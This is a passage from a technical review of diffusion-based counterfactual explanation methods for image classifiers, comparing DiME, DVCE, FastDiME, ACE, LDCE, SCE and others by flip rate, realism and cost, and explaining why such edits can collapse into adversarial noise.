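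Jeanneret and colleagues tested whether the full denoising was worth the extra computation by comparing DiME, on a small set of faces, with variants that need less. The probabilities in the table are averages over the successful edits.

| Where the program computes the gradient | Flip rate | Probability of the target class |
|---|---|---|
| On the fully denoised image (DiME) | 97.9% | 0.92 |
| On the fully denoised image, stopping once the prediction flips | 97.3% | 0.65 |
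| On the original photograph at every step | 70.0% | 0.86 |
| On the current noisy image | 19.7% | 0.70 |
| Nowhere (no guidance) | 8.6% | 0.74 |

Adding noise and removing it again flipped 8.6% of the predictions without any guidance, so the gradient on the noisy image accounts for only about 11 percentage points. Gradients on the original photograph work better because that image is clean, but they don't reflect the changes already made. The program therefore keeps pushing the image in much the same direction, and this variant produced the largest and least realistic edits. Stopping early hardly affects the flip rate but leaves many images just across the decision boundary.

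### DVCE: a one-step estimate and normalised gradients

Augustin and colleagues published DVCE in the same year, for classifiers trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They replace the full denoising with a single run of the diffusion network. The network predicts the noise $\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$ in the current image, and subtracting all of it at once gives an estimate of the clean image:

$$\hat{x}_t = \frac{x_t - \sigma_t\, \epsilon_\theta(x_t)}{\alpha_t}$$

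With only one run between the noisy image and the estimate, the program can afford to compute the gradient exactly. The derivative of the estimate is

$$\frac{\partial \hat{x}_t}{\partial x_t} = \frac{1}{\alpha_t}\left(I - \sigma_t\, \frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta}{\partial x_t}\right)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. DiME's shortcut keeps only the first term. For a perfect denoiser, the whole expression is proportional to the covariance of the clean images that could lie behind the noisy one. Multiplying by it strengthens changes that are still open, such as the shape of a mouth, and weakens changes that no realistic image would contain. In theory this should filter out much adversarial noise. In practice it was not enough for standard classifiers, so Augustin and colleagues bring in a second, robust classifier to correct the gradient.

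They add a distance term so that the edit stays close to the original. Both gradients are divided by their own length before the program combines them:

$$g = C_c\, \frac{\nabla_{x_t} \log p(y \mid \hat{x}_t)}{\lVert \nabla_{x_t} \log p(y \mid \hat{x}_t) \rVert_2} \;-\; C_d\, \frac{\nabla_{x_t} \lVert \hat{x}_t - x \rVert_1}{\lVert \nabla_{x_t} \lVert \hat{x}_t - x \rVert_1 \rVert_2}$$

The program also multiplies $g$ by the variance of the step and by the length of the diffusion model's predicted image, which keeps the guidance in proportion to that image. Augustin and colleagues use $C_c = 0.1$ and $C_d = 0.15$ for every image and classifier.

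The classifier can change the image even though the distance weight is larger than the classifier weight, because an L1 gradient spreads its pull evenly across the values. A rough calculation can show this if we ignore the denoiser and assume that every value has moved slightly from the original. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, so a pull of total length 0.15 comes to about 0.0003 per value. If the classifier's gradient falls evenly on a tenth of the values, its push on each is about 0.0007, twice the pull. The push would exceed the pull as long as it fell on fewer than about 44% of the values. The edit therefore concentrates where the classifier is most sensitive, and the rest of the picture stays near the original.

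Without normalisation, suitable weights vary from image to image. Augustin and colleagues tested this with Blended Diffusion, an earlier editing method that they adapted to make counterfactuals. They kept the classifier weight fixed and raised the distance weight from 100 to 500 and then 1,000. When they tried to turn a weasel into a guinea pig, the classifier's confidence in the target class fell from 0.86 to 0.12 and then 0.05. When they tried to turn a lynx into a cheetah, it fell from 0.67 to 0.38, then rose to 0.77. With its usual setting, DVCE reached confidences of 1.00 and 0.99 on these two images.

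Normalisation also has a disadvantage when the goal is the smallest edit. The ordinary gradient of the log probability shrinks towards zero as the classifier becomes certain, but a normalised gradient always has the same length, so it keeps pushing at full strength after the prediction has flipped. This suits Augustin and colleagues, who want high confidence in the target class, but it carries the edit well past the decision boundary. Normalised terms also no longer correspond to a fixed probability distribution, so the program is not sampling from the product of two distributions. The unnormalised L1 term would be the score of a distribution like the Laplace neighbourhood that Yeats and colleagues used two years later.

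DVCE starts from level 100 of 200, so one edit takes 100 runs of the diffusion network, each with a backward pass for the gradient. Augustin and colleagues compared starting points at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the schedule by eye, and chose half as the best compromise between closeness to the original and visible features of the new class. In one example, a Siamese cat became an Egyptian cat with a confidence of 0.76 when the edit started at a quarter, and 0.99 when it started at half. A batch of six edits took three minutes on one graphics card, or five with the additional robust classifier. The method can still produce blurred images, and it works less well when the original photograph looks nothing like the target class.

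### What the one-step estimate saves and risks

Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, put the one-step estimate into DiME. Their method, FastDiME, keeps DiME's loss, its starting level on faces and its simple rescaling of the gradient, and drops the full denoising. The number of network runs then grows in proportion to the number of steps instead of its square. They timed 1,000 smile edits on the same graphics card:

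| Method | Time for 1,000 edits | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| DiME | 12 h 10 min | 1.6 GB |
| GMD | 1 h 46 min | 4.2 GB |
| FastDiME without its mask | 36 min | 1.6 GB |
| FastDiME | 46 min | 1.6 GB |

GMD, first developed for another purpose, uses the one-step estimate and computes the gradient back through the diffusion network, as DVCE does. Computing this exact gradient makes GMD take about three times as long as FastDiME without a mask and use more than twice as much memory. DiME avoids computing the gradient through the whole diffusion process, although Weng and colleagues describe it as doing so. Its long running time comes from repeated denoising.

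The one-step estimate approximates the average of all the clean images that could lie behind the noisy one, while full denoising produces one of them. If a pixel could equally well be black or white, full denoising makes it one or the other, but the one-step estimate makes it mid-grey, which may never occur in a real photograph. At high noise levels this averaging blurs the estimate, so the classifier again receives an image unlike those it was trained on.

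Weng and colleagues acknowledge that the average is blurry, but argue that it gives a steadier gradient than DiME's, which changes with each random clean image. In a simulation with two-dimensional points, FastDiME's path to the target class was more direct than DiME's. On faces, FastDiME flipped 99.0% of smile predictions, compared with 97.2% for DiME, though its FID was slightly worse (4.18 compared with 3.17).

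Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *MaskDiME*, found a much larger loss. When they replaced DiME's full denoising with the one-step estimate and changed nothing else, the flip rate for smiles dropped from 97.2% to 55.2% and FID rose from 3.17 to 95.76. FastDiME restricts its changes to part of the image in the later steps, and this comparison did not, which may explain some of the disagreement. Making the guidance eight times stronger brought the flip rate to 100%, but left visible artefacts and an FID of 15.94. A flip rate is therefore not enough evidence by itself, since a strong enough gradient can flip every prediction while damaging the picture. Guo and colleagues then confined the stronger guidance to the regions with the largest classifier gradients. This version had a flip rate of 100% and an FID of 0.71, and ran more than 30 times faster than DiME.

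Results on faces may not carry over to other photographs. Guo and colleagues list flip rates from an earlier paper for three pairs of ImageNet classes, such as sorrel horses and zebras. DiME flipped no predictions, FastDiME flipped 14% to 20%, and DVCE flipped 58% to 99%. DVCE's normalised gradients probably help, because Augustin and colleagues designed them to work across images and classifiers. But the comparison doesn't isolate their effect, because DVCE also differs from the other two in its starting level and distance term.

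In *FiRe* (August 2026), Zeng, Guo and colleagues tried to get a good clean image without the repeated denoising. They train a different kind of generator, Pixel Mean Flow, to turn a noisy image into a clean one in a single run. Their program mixes the photograph with 40% noise, then adjusts the mixture up to 15 times without lowering the noise level. It checks the clean image after each adjustment and stops when the classifier gives the target class a probability of at least 0.85.

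Holding the noise level constant flipped more predictions, even with no restriction on where changes could occur. Using the same generator and 15 adjustments on larger face photographs, Zeng and colleagues flipped 95.2% of smile predictions when the noise level stayed constant and 90.3% when it fell step by step. A single adjustment flipped only 41.6%. The full method flipped 99.9% with or without early stopping, but stopping early lowered FID from 3.47 to 1.98 and reduced the number of other facial attributes that changed.

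FiRe made 1,000 edits in 6.4 minutes, about three times as fast as MaskDiME. But it needs a new generator for every dataset, and training one on CelebA took 20.4 hours on four graphics cards. FiRe saves roughly 13 minutes per 1,000 edits, so someone who already has a suitable diffusion model would have to make nearly 100,000 edits before the time saved exceeded the training time.

### Using only the classifier's predictions

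All these methods need the classifier's gradient, which its owner may be unwilling to release. *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) introduces TIME, a method that needs only the predicted labels. It uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator, and leaves its weights unchanged.

TIME first learns new "words" for the prompt. Each is a list of numbers, which is also how Stable Diffusion represents real words, and training adjusts these numbers until prompts containing the new word help the model denoise a given set of images. One set of words describes the whole training collection, for example centred portraits of faces. TIME then sorts the training images by the classifier's predictions and learns separate words for each predicted class. The words for "smiling" therefore come from all the images that the classifier labels as smiling,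 including any it gets wrong.

To edit a photograph, the program works backwards from it to a partly noisy image, using a prompt with the words for the current prediction. It then denoises that image with the words for the target class. The inversion method, EDICT, updates two linked copies of the image in turn so that every step can be undone exactly. Ordinary classifier-free guidance left many photographs nearly unchanged, so Jeanneret and colleagues replaced the prediction without a prompt by a prediction for the original class:

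$$\tilde\epsilon = (1 + w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, C_{target}) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, C_{source})$$

Here $C_{target}$ and $C_{source}$ are the two prompts. The formula pushes the image away from the original class as well as towards the new one. In a test on 1,000 faces, this change raised the flip rate from 75.9% to 92.9%.

The program runs the classifier again only after finishing the edit. If the prediction has not flipped, the program repeats the edit with more noise or stronger guidance. After any repeats, TIME flipped 97.1% of smile predictions and 89.9% of age predictions, while DiME flipped 97.0% of both. TIME took 45 seconds per edit, and DiME took 163. Raising the noise and guidance makes a flip more likely but alters the person more. Increasing the inversion steps from 25 to 35 and the guidance weight from 3 to 5 raised the flip rate from 30.1% to 95.0%, but lowered a measure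 of facial similarity to the original from 0.90 to 0.63.

TIME did worse on street scenes, where the classifier predicted whether a car should stop or move forward. TIME flipped 81.8% of predictions but altered most of each picture, so a viewer can't tell which alteration changed the prediction. Some edits were still informative, such as one that removed red lights and added motion blur to change "stop" to "forward".

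Using only predicted labels also limits what the edits can show about a particular classifier. Suppose two classifiers give every training image the same label, one relying on mouths and the other on cheeks. TIME would learn the same words for both and make the same first edit to a given photograph. The choice of classifier could affect the result only through the repeated attempts. Gradients, by contrast, can differ between two classifiers even where their predictions agree.

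### Building the classifier into the generator

*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, July 2026) takes a different approach to noisy images. Its method, C-VCE, trains a classifier as part of the diffusion network. The middle of the network contains a concept bottleneck, a layer that predicts named attributes such as "smiling" or "young" and passes them to the rest of the network. The network learns to predict both the noise and the attributes. Because the built-in classifier always works on noisy inputs, it learns to handle them.

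To edit a face, the user overwrites an attribute, for example by changing "smiling" from 0 to 1. The network then predicts the noise twice, once with the new attributes and once with those it infers from the image, and classifier-free guidance amplifies the difference. The edit doesn't require a gradient to pass from a clean image to a noisy one.

To keep the edit close to the original, Oueslati and colleagues use a Gaussian pull like that of Yeats and colleagues, but with the scale $r$ set to zero. This allows no deviation, so near the end of denoising the pull would turn the image back into the original. They therefore apply guidance in the part of the image they want to change and the pull in the rest. They select the part to change using a classifier's gradient on a one-step estimate of the clean image. They describe this classifier as external in their overview diagram, so C-VCE still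 seems to use a separate classifier for this step.

Oueslati and colleagues compared C-VCE with a version of DVCE that works on compressed images. On smiles, C-VCE had a flip rate of 97.9%, against 99.8% for the DVCE version, and its edits were about 31% smaller in L1 distance. The flip rate measures whether a separate classifier recognises the new attribute, so it doesn't directly test the built-in classifier that the edits are supposed to explain.

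C-VCE cannot explain an arbitrary existing classifier. To examine the classifier it already uses, a hospital would have to train a new diffusion network, and the edits would show how that network's own classifier relates attributes to images. DiME and DVCE can use the existing classifier as it is.

Oueslati and colleagues compared DVCE and C-VCE by trying to add beards to photographs of women, a combination that is rare in CelebA. The DVCE version changed the separate classifier's prediction to "beard" in 74.8% of cases, often by pasting on implausible facial hair, while C-VCE changed it in only 1.3%. The researchers regard C-VCE's behaviour as consistent with the training data, and its images look more natural. But C-VCE almost never produces the image someone would need to test how a classifier responds to a bearded woman.

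## What keeps the edit from being adversarial noise?

An edit made with a diffusion model can still be an adversarial example. Augustin and colleagues showed this by guiding DVCE with the uncorrected gradient of a Swin transformer, a standard classifier trained on ImageNet. When they tried to turn a ladybug into a weevil, the classifier's confidence in "weevil" reached 0.99, but the picture hardly changed. The picture also hardly changed when they tried to turn a ringlet butterfly into a monarch, and confidence in "monarch" reached 0.47.

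The diffusion model allows such edits because it favours realistic images, and a photograph with invisible changes is still realistic. These changes can have a large combined effect because an image has so many pixel values. Suppose an image has 196,608 values, and raising any one of them by 1 would move the target class's raw score by 0.01, up for some values and down for others. Shifting every value by 0.004, about one brightness level in an ordinary image file, in whichever direction raises the score would increase it by about 7.9 and multiply the odds of the target class by more than 2,500. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out and change the score by about 0.02. Denoising removes some of the adversarial pattern, but the guidance adds it back at every step.

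*Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (Ilanchezian, Boreiko et al., 2023) reports the same problem in photographs of the retina. It uses DVCE to add or remove signs of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. When a standard classifier guided the edit, the lesions added to healthy eyes were hardly noticeable. Removing lesions from diseased eyes worked much better with the same kind of guidance. The diffusion model can apparently erase lesions with little help from the classifier, so a successful edit from "diseased" to "healthy" is weak evidence that the classifier relied on the lesions that were removed.

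### Borrowing a robust classifier's gradient

Augustin and colleagues use a second, robust classifier to correct the gradient of the classifier under study. Adversarial training makes a classifier less sensitive to small changes designed to fool it, so more of its gradient points towards visible features of the class. But following only the robust classifier's gradient would explain that classifier instead of the one under study. Their method, cone projection, therefore uses the robust classifier's gradient but keeps it within a fixed angle of the other classifier's gradient.

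Let $v$ be the gradient of the classifier under study and $w$ the gradient of the robust one. The cone contains every direction within an angle $\alpha$ of $v$, and Augustin and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 30°. If $w$ already lies inside the cone, the program uses it unchanged. Otherwise it computes

$$u = \cos\alpha\, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert} + \sin\alpha\, \frac{w_\perp}{\lVert w_\perp \rVert}, \qquad P(w) = \langle u, w \rangle\, u$$

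where $w_\perp$ is the part of $w$ at right angles to $v$, and $\langle u, w \rangle$ is the dot product. The vector $u$ has length 1 and lies on the edge of the cone, on the side nearest to $w$.

In two dimensions, let $v = (1, 0)$ and $w = (0, 1)$, so that the two classifiers' directions are at right angles. Then $u = (0.866, 0.5)$, the dot product of $w$ and $u$ is 0.5, and the result is $(0.433, 0.25)$. This direction raises the score of the classifier under study, because its first component is positive, and also moves the image partly in the robust classifier's direction. DVCE then rescales the result to length 1, which gives $u$ again.

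Augustin and colleagues state that for any cone angle below 90°, the result always points in a direction that raises the target class's probability under the classifier being explained. Their printed formula does not guarantee this. If $\theta$ is the angle between $v$ and $w$, the dot product of the result with $v$ is

$$\langle P(w), v \rangle = \lVert v \rVert\, \lVert w \rVert \cos(\theta - \alpha) \cos\alpha$$

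The dot product $\langle u, w \rangle$ becomes negative when $\theta$ exceeds 90° + $\alpha$, which is 120° for their cone. For example, if $w = (-0.866, 0.5)$, which lies 150° from $v$, the dot product is −0.5 and the result is $(-0.433, -0.25)$. This vector points in the opposite direction to $u$, and after rescaling it pushes the image away from the target class at full strength. A true projection would return the nearest point in the cone, which here is its tip, the zero vector, so the classifiers would give no guidance at that step.

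Such strong disagreement is probably rare. In *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) measured the angle between the two gradients while making 100 edits. It exceeded 60° about 97.7% of the time. They point out that two random directions in a space with so many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. At 90° the formula works as intended.

A more serious concern is that the robust classifier may be responsible for much of the visible change. Farid and colleagues found that the robust gradient almost never falls inside the cone, so DVCE nearly always moves along $u$. By squared length, $u$ is 75% the tested classifier's gradient and 25% the robust classifier's. Yet when they removed the tested classifier and used only the robust one, the edited images looked very similar. They conclude that the changes cannot be attributed to the tested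 classifier alone. A likely reason is that denoising removes much of the standard classifier's noisy contribution, while the robust classifier's contribution builds up into visible features. Augustin and colleagues' test of different cone angles fits this explanation. The edits often showed no features of the target class at 15° or less, where the robust part makes up at most 7% of the squared length, but all of them showed such features at 30° and above.

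Augustin and colleagues also tried three different robust classifiers as helpers. Changing the helper altered the edits for a given classifier about as much as changing the random seed did. This shows that the choice of helper matters little, but all three had been trained to resist the same kinds of attack and may have supplied the same features. Edits toward a Granny Smith apple give better evidence that the classifier under study has some influence. The robust classifier's own edits added text to the picture, but the cone-projected edits for two standard classifiers did not. A user can check for the robust classifier's influence by repeating each edit with that classifier alone. Only differences between the two edits are evidence about the classifier under study.

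Cone projection also requires a robust classifier as a helper. On the retinal photographs, Ilanchezian and colleagues' robust classifier produced clearly visible lesions, and cone projection produced lesions that were almost as good. But the robust classifier was worse at diagnosis, with an accuracy averaged over the two classes of 74.4%, compared with 80.7% for the standard classifier. Ilanchezian and colleagues therefore preferred to explain the standard classifier and use the robust one only as a helper. Ten eye doctors and AI specialists tried to pick out the edited photograph from sets of three. They succeeded 36.3% of the time, when guessing would give 33%. The lesions looked real, but the experiment could not show which of the two classifiers they came from.

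### Attacking through a filter

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, do without a second classifier. Their method, ACE, runs an ordinary adversarial attack but places a diffusion model between the image and the classifier. The attack looks for an image $x'$ that minimises

$$L_{class}\big(F_\tau(x'),\, y'\big) + \lambda_d\, d(x', x)$$

where $y'$ is the target class, $x$ is the original photograph and $d$ is an L1 or L2 distance. The filter $F_\tau$ adds noise to the image up to a low level $\tau$ and then removes it with the diffusion model. On CelebA faces, this takes 5 steps on a scale of 50. The program computes the gradient through all the denoising steps and updates the image 50 times.

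The filter will probably remove a faint pattern that fools the classifier, because the added noise hides the pattern and the denoiser replaces it with ordinary detail. The attack therefore has to make larger, more coherent changes, such as altering the shape of a mouth. Afterward, a repainting step restores the parts of the photograph that the attack changed only slightly.

ACE needs about 500 runs of the diffusion network per edit, compared with about 1,800 for DiME. A short filter reduces computation and preserves more of the photograph, because more noise could change the object's class before the attack had any effect. But it also limits how much the picture can change. On ImageNet, ACE switched the classifier's label between zebra and sorrel horse in only 47% of cases with the L1 distance and 81% with L2. In the 2024 version of *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, Schrodi,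 Farid and colleagues found that ACE left ImageNet photographs almost untouched, which made it hard to see what the classifier had relied on.

ACE uses no classifier other than the one under study, so it avoids DVCE's main problem, but its edits still depend partly on the filter. If the classifier relies on fine texture that the filter removes, the search receives almost no signal to change that texture. The attack can also adapt to the particular filter, so that some edits flip the prediction after that filter but not after a closely related one. To save time, Jeanneret and colleagues use a shortened denoising schedule during the search. Before repainting, 99.8% of the smile edits flipped the prediction with no filter. After another pass through a filter with the same shortened schedule, 99.97% did, but only 93.4% did after a pass with the full schedule.

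Jeanneret and colleagues also tested one of ACE's results without a generator. Many edits that changed "young" to "old" had added a frown. The researchers photographed one person with and without a frown in the same setting, and the classifier's output changed from "young" to "old" when the person frowned. One person is a small sample, but the test is useful because neither the filter nor the diffusion model can have caused the result.

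### Keeping only the gradients that the generator agrees with

Farid and colleagues developed a third remedy, LDCE, in which the diffusion model edits an autoencoder's compressed code for the photograph and the autoencoder's decoder turns the edited code back into pixels. They hoped that the code would keep the meaningful content and leave fine detail to the decoder. But when they searched the code with a classifier's gradient and no diffusion model, the changes were imperceptible, so compression alone was not enough. Adding the diffusion model made the changes more meaningful, but many images were still blurry and unrealistic.

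They therefore added a filter called consensus guidance. It relies on the difference that classifier-free guidance amplifies, between the noise predictions with and without the target class. This difference acts as the gradient of an implicit classifier inside the diffusion model, so it should point the same way as the gradient of the classifier under study. LDCE compares the two at each position $i$ in the code:

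$$\tilde g_i = \begin{cases} g_i & \text{if the angle between } g_i \text{ and } \big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, y') - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)\big)_i \text{ is at most } \gamma \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy code and $g$ is the tested classifier's gradient, converted into a noise prediction. LDCE leaves $g$ unchanged where the two directions roughly agree. Elsewhere it deletes $g$, and the diffusion model denoises that position without guidance.

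A smaller $\gamma$ makes the filter stricter. With Stable Diffusion as the generator, Schrodi and colleagues used 50° on ImageNet and 90° on faces. Stable Diffusion's code has four numbers at each position, so the filter compares directions in four dimensions. If the classifier's gradient pointed in random directions, about 12% of positions would pass at 50° and half would pass at 90°. On faces, the filter therefore removes only gradients that point away from the implicit classifier's direction.

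Schrodi and colleagues tested LDCE on a standard ImageNet classifier with two generators, one trained on ImageNet's classes and the other Stable Diffusion, which needed no training on ImageNet.

| Generator | Flip rate without the filter | Flip rate with the filter | FID without the filter | FID with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet classes | 98.4% | 83.1% | 21.7 | 14.0 |
| Stable Diffusion | 98.5% | 84.4% | 38.0 | 21.0 |

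The filter made the images more realistic but lowered the flip rate by about 15 percentage points. For the first generator, the average L2 size of the edits barely changed, so smaller edits alone don't explain the better FID. Some of the lost flips were probably adversarial, but others may have shown something real about the classifier, and the flip rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

This uncertainty affects what an LDCE edit can show. The implicit classifier cannot add features of its own, as DVCE's robust classifier can, because every gradient that passes the filter comes from the tested classifier. But it can block features that the tested classifier uses. Schrodi and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend making several edits with different random noise, since a feature that the filter suppresses in one edit may appear in another. That will not help if the tested classifier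 relies on a feature that the generator never associates with the class. For example, if the classifier has learned to recognise a fish by a photographer's watermark, the filter may remove that part of the gradient every time.

LDCE can still reveal real errors. A standard classifier had mistaken a young bald eagle for a kite, and LDCE's edit corrected the prediction by giving the bird a white head, which bald eagles lack when young. To check for this weakness on real photographs, Schrodi and colleagues collected 50 pictures of young bald eagles from the internet. The classifier got 88% of them wrong.

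LDCE was also faster than the other two methods on the same graphics card. Farid and colleagues used LDCE with Stable Diffusion to make four edits in 156 seconds, while DVCE took 210 seconds for four and ACE took 184 seconds for one. The user still has to choose the threshold and guidance strength for each dataset.

### Why a realistic edit can still exploit a quirk

DVCE, ACE and LDCE all try to prevent changes that look like noise. But a classifier can also make mistakes on realistic images. A classifier with 95% accuracy on ordinary test photographs misclassifies 5% of them, even though they are unedited. A search restricted to realistic images can still find such a mistake near the original photograph and return it as the explanation.

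Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, describe these mistakes as local variations that do not represent the classifier's broader behaviour. An invented example shows how they mislead a search. Let $s$ measure how dark a person's hair is in a series of realistic portraits, from 0 for blond to 1 for black. Suppose that a classifier says "blond" whenever this score is positive:

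$$f(s) = 1 - 2s - 0.5 \sin(30s)$$

The overall trend, $1 - 2s$, crosses zero at $s = 0.5$, when the hair is halfway to black. The sine term adds a ripple that makes the score first fall below zero at about $s = 0.26$ and become positive again by 0.28. A search for the smallest edit would stop at 0.26 and return a realistic portrait of someone with slightly darker blond hair. The prediction does flip there, but a little more darkening would flip it back. Averaging the score over one full ripple, about 0.21 wide, removes the sine term and leaves the crossing at 0.5.

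A real classifier has far too many inputs to average in this way. Bender and colleagues get a similar effect through distillation, which trains a second network to imitate the classifier's outputs. They train this copy on adversarially altered images and on blends of two images, soften the labels, and give the network smoother activation functions. These steps discourage the copy from reproducing sudden local changes. Their method, SCE, published in June 2025, then follows the copy's gradient through a diffusion model. It runs the original classifier after each update and stops once the original's prediction flips.

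The copy therefore determines the direction of the edit, while the original determines when it is finished. An SCE edit describes the original classifier only to the extent that the copy relies on the same features. The smoothing also removes some of the original's real behaviour. In the hair example, the original classifier does classify the portrait as "not blond" at 0.26, so smoothing is unsuitable for finding out how it treats that particular portrait. SCE is better suited to finding out what the classifier responds to in general. It also requires training a new copy for each classifier.

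### Testing the flips on a separate copy

Bender and colleagues measure how many flips depend on the classifier's local quirks. They distil the original classifier again, starting from different random weights, and test the copy on every edit that flipped the original. The non-adversarial rate is the share of these edits that also flip the copy. The copy should have learned the original's general behaviour but not its accidental weaknesses, so an edit that exploits such a weakness should fail to flip the copy.

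The comparison covers four methods on CelebA, using one classifier for blond hair and another for smiles. The table also lists the product of the two rates, which is the share of all attempted edits that flipped both the original and the copy.

| Classifier | Method | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Share of attempts that flipped both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond | FastDiME | 75.0% | 52.3% | 39% |
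| Blond | DiME | 92.0% | 64.1% | 59% |
| Blond | ACE | 51.0% | 80.4% | 41% |
| Blond | SCE | 91.0% | 97.8% | 89% |
| Smile | FastDiME | 100.0% | 78.0% | 78% |
| Smile | DiME | 100.0% | 91.0% | 91% |
| Smile | ACE | 99.0% | 98.0% | 97% |
| Smile | SCE | 81.0% | 92.6% | 75% |

On blond hair, almost half of FastDiME's successful edits failed on the copy, even though a diffusion model had made them. ACE's successful edits carried over more often than DiME's, but ACE succeeded so much less often that DiME produced more edits that flipped both networks. SCE did best by a wide margin. But on smiles, ACE had the highest non-adversarial rate, and SCE produced the smallest share of edits that flipped both networks.

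The measure may favour SCE, because SCE searches on one distilled copy of the classifier and the test uses another. Two copies of the same classifier can share features that the original lacks, especially if they were trained in the same way. An edit designed to change one copy's prediction is then likely to change the other's. A fairer test would use a network trained separately on the original labelled photographs, though that network might disagree with the original classifier for legitimate reasons.

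Bender and colleagues' experiment with parts of SCE removed is less open to this objection, since it also measured flips of the original classifier. On simple synthetic images of squares, the full method flipped every prediction, and 96.1% of the flips carried over to the copy. Without the diffusion model, it flipped 48.5%, and 41.4% of those carried over. Without the smoothed copy, it flipped 2%. For this classifier at least, the search needed smoother gradients to reach the decision boundary and a diffusion model to avoid adversarial changes.

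An edit can flip the original classifier but not its distilled copy without being adversarial noise. Distillation is imperfect, so the two decision boundaries differ slightly, and the edit may end just past the original's boundary but short of the copy's. An edit that flips both classifiers may still have changed the wrong feature. If the original recognises blond hair partly by makeup, a good copy will have learned to do the same, and an edit that only removes the makeup can flip them both.

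## How small should the edit be, and how is smallness measured?

A small edit narrows down what could have changed the classifier's output. Replacing a photograph of a cat with any photograph of a dog will usually change the prediction, but the two pictures also differ in pose, lighting and background, so the change doesn't show which difference mattered. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024) describes a less extreme case, in which an existing method edited a photograph of a jay until the classifier predicted a bulbul, another bird. The edit altered the bird's head and feathers, the texture of the branch and the copyright caption, and any of these could have changed the prediction.

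Class-changing edits need to be small for a different reason. They test whether a classifier detects a small change of class. In both cases, the change in what the picture shows should stay small, and a norm does not measure that change.

### Why no norm matches the true class

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define this mismatch formally. A distance $d$ is aligned with the true labels if, for every image $x$, every image $x_1$ of the same class and every image $x_2$ of another class,

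$$d(x, x_1) < d(x, x_2)$$

The distance is misaligned if even one image of another class is at least as close to $x$ as some image of the same class. Alignment is a very strict condition, because it requires a photograph of a cat to be closer to every other photograph of a cat, indoors or outdoors, than to a copy of itself in which a dog has replaced the cat. Almost any low-norm edit that changes the class violates it, because unrelated photographs of the original class usually differ from the original in far more pixels than the edited image does.

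Two ImageNet examples from Tramèr and colleagues show that, even for small changes, norms fail to distinguish edits that replace the object from edits that barely alter the image. An edit with an L2 norm of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, and one with a norm of 22 replaces a hermit crab with a strawberry. Random noise with the same norms leaves both animals in place and would be hardly noticeable.

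The difference lies in how the change is distributed. Suppose the image has 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 color values between 0 and 1. An L2 norm of 19 spread evenly over them changes each value by about 0.05, which looks like faint grain. If each altered value changes by 0.5 instead, the same norm covers about 480 pixels, or 1% of the picture, which is enough to replace a small object. Tramèr and colleagues therefore expect the problem in any collection of photographs that contains small objects. L-infinity has the same weakness. They cite earlier work in which changing each value by at most 16/255, or about 0.06, made a cat look like a printed shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is also an ImageNet class.

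Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a perfectly aligned distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. Someone with an aligned distance could take one labelled photograph from each class and give any new image the label of the nearest one. This label must be correct, because the example from the image's own class is closer than all the others. Ten labelled photographs would then be enough to classify CIFAR-10 without error. Conversely, someone with a perfect classifier can set the distance between two images to 0 if they belong to the same class and 1 if they don't, which satisfies the definition of an aligned distance.

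The lemma covers only perfect alignment over all images, so it doesn't rule out a distance that works for most small edits. The 0-or-1 distance also shows that alignment isn't enough. If two edits turn the same cat into a dog, one by changing the animal and the other by changing the whole scene, this distance gives both a size of 1. Choosing between them requires a measure of how much else has changed.

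### Starting noise and distance penalties

For methods that start from a partly noised photograph, the amount of noise limits how far the edit can go. Jeanneret and colleagues set the noise level for ACE by adding noise to photographs and removing it without any attack. They chose a level at which the result still looked like the original and the classifier gave it the same label.

FiRe holds the noise level constant while adjusting an image. Zeng and colleagues tried different noise levels when using it to edit smiles in CelebA-HQ, a higher-resolution version of CelebA. The third column of the table shows how many of 40 facial attributes changed on average, according to a separate network.

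| Noise in the mixture | Flip rate | Attributes changed | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 87.3% | 3.16 | 5.37 |
| 40% | 99.9% | 1.22 | 1.98 |
| 60% | 99.9% | 1.78 | 8.14 |
| 80% | 99.9% | 2.20 | 12.6 |

Above 40%, more noise made the edits broader and less realistic without flipping more predictions. Zeng and colleagues say that 20% noise preserves the photograph but flips fewer predictions because it leaves too little room for change. The attribute counts don't fit the claim that low noise preserves the photograph, since the edits made with the least noise changed the most attributes. Starting with less noise therefore doesn't guarantee a smaller edit. One possible reason is that FiRe stops only once an edit succeeds, so with too little room to change the smile, the search may run longer and accumulate side effects.

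A distance penalty limits the edit more directly. L1 penalties concentrate the change, as the Laplace neighbourhood does, and Jeanneret and colleagues found that ACE's edits to faces were more local with L1 than with L2. They leave the choice of penalty to the user, because a smile takes up a small part of the face while age affects most of it. On ImageNet, the L1 version flipped the prediction less often than the L2 version. It succeeded in 77% of edits between cheetahs and cougars, compared with 95% for L2, and in 85% of edits between Egyptian and Persian cats, compared with 97%.

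Edits that changed fewer pixels also did not reliably change fewer attributes. For smiles in CelebA, the L1 edits changed 2.94 attributes on average and the L2 edits changed 2.77. In CelebA-HQ, the L1 edits changed fewer attributes than the L2 edits, 1.56 compared with 1.87.

### Editing pixels or a compressed code

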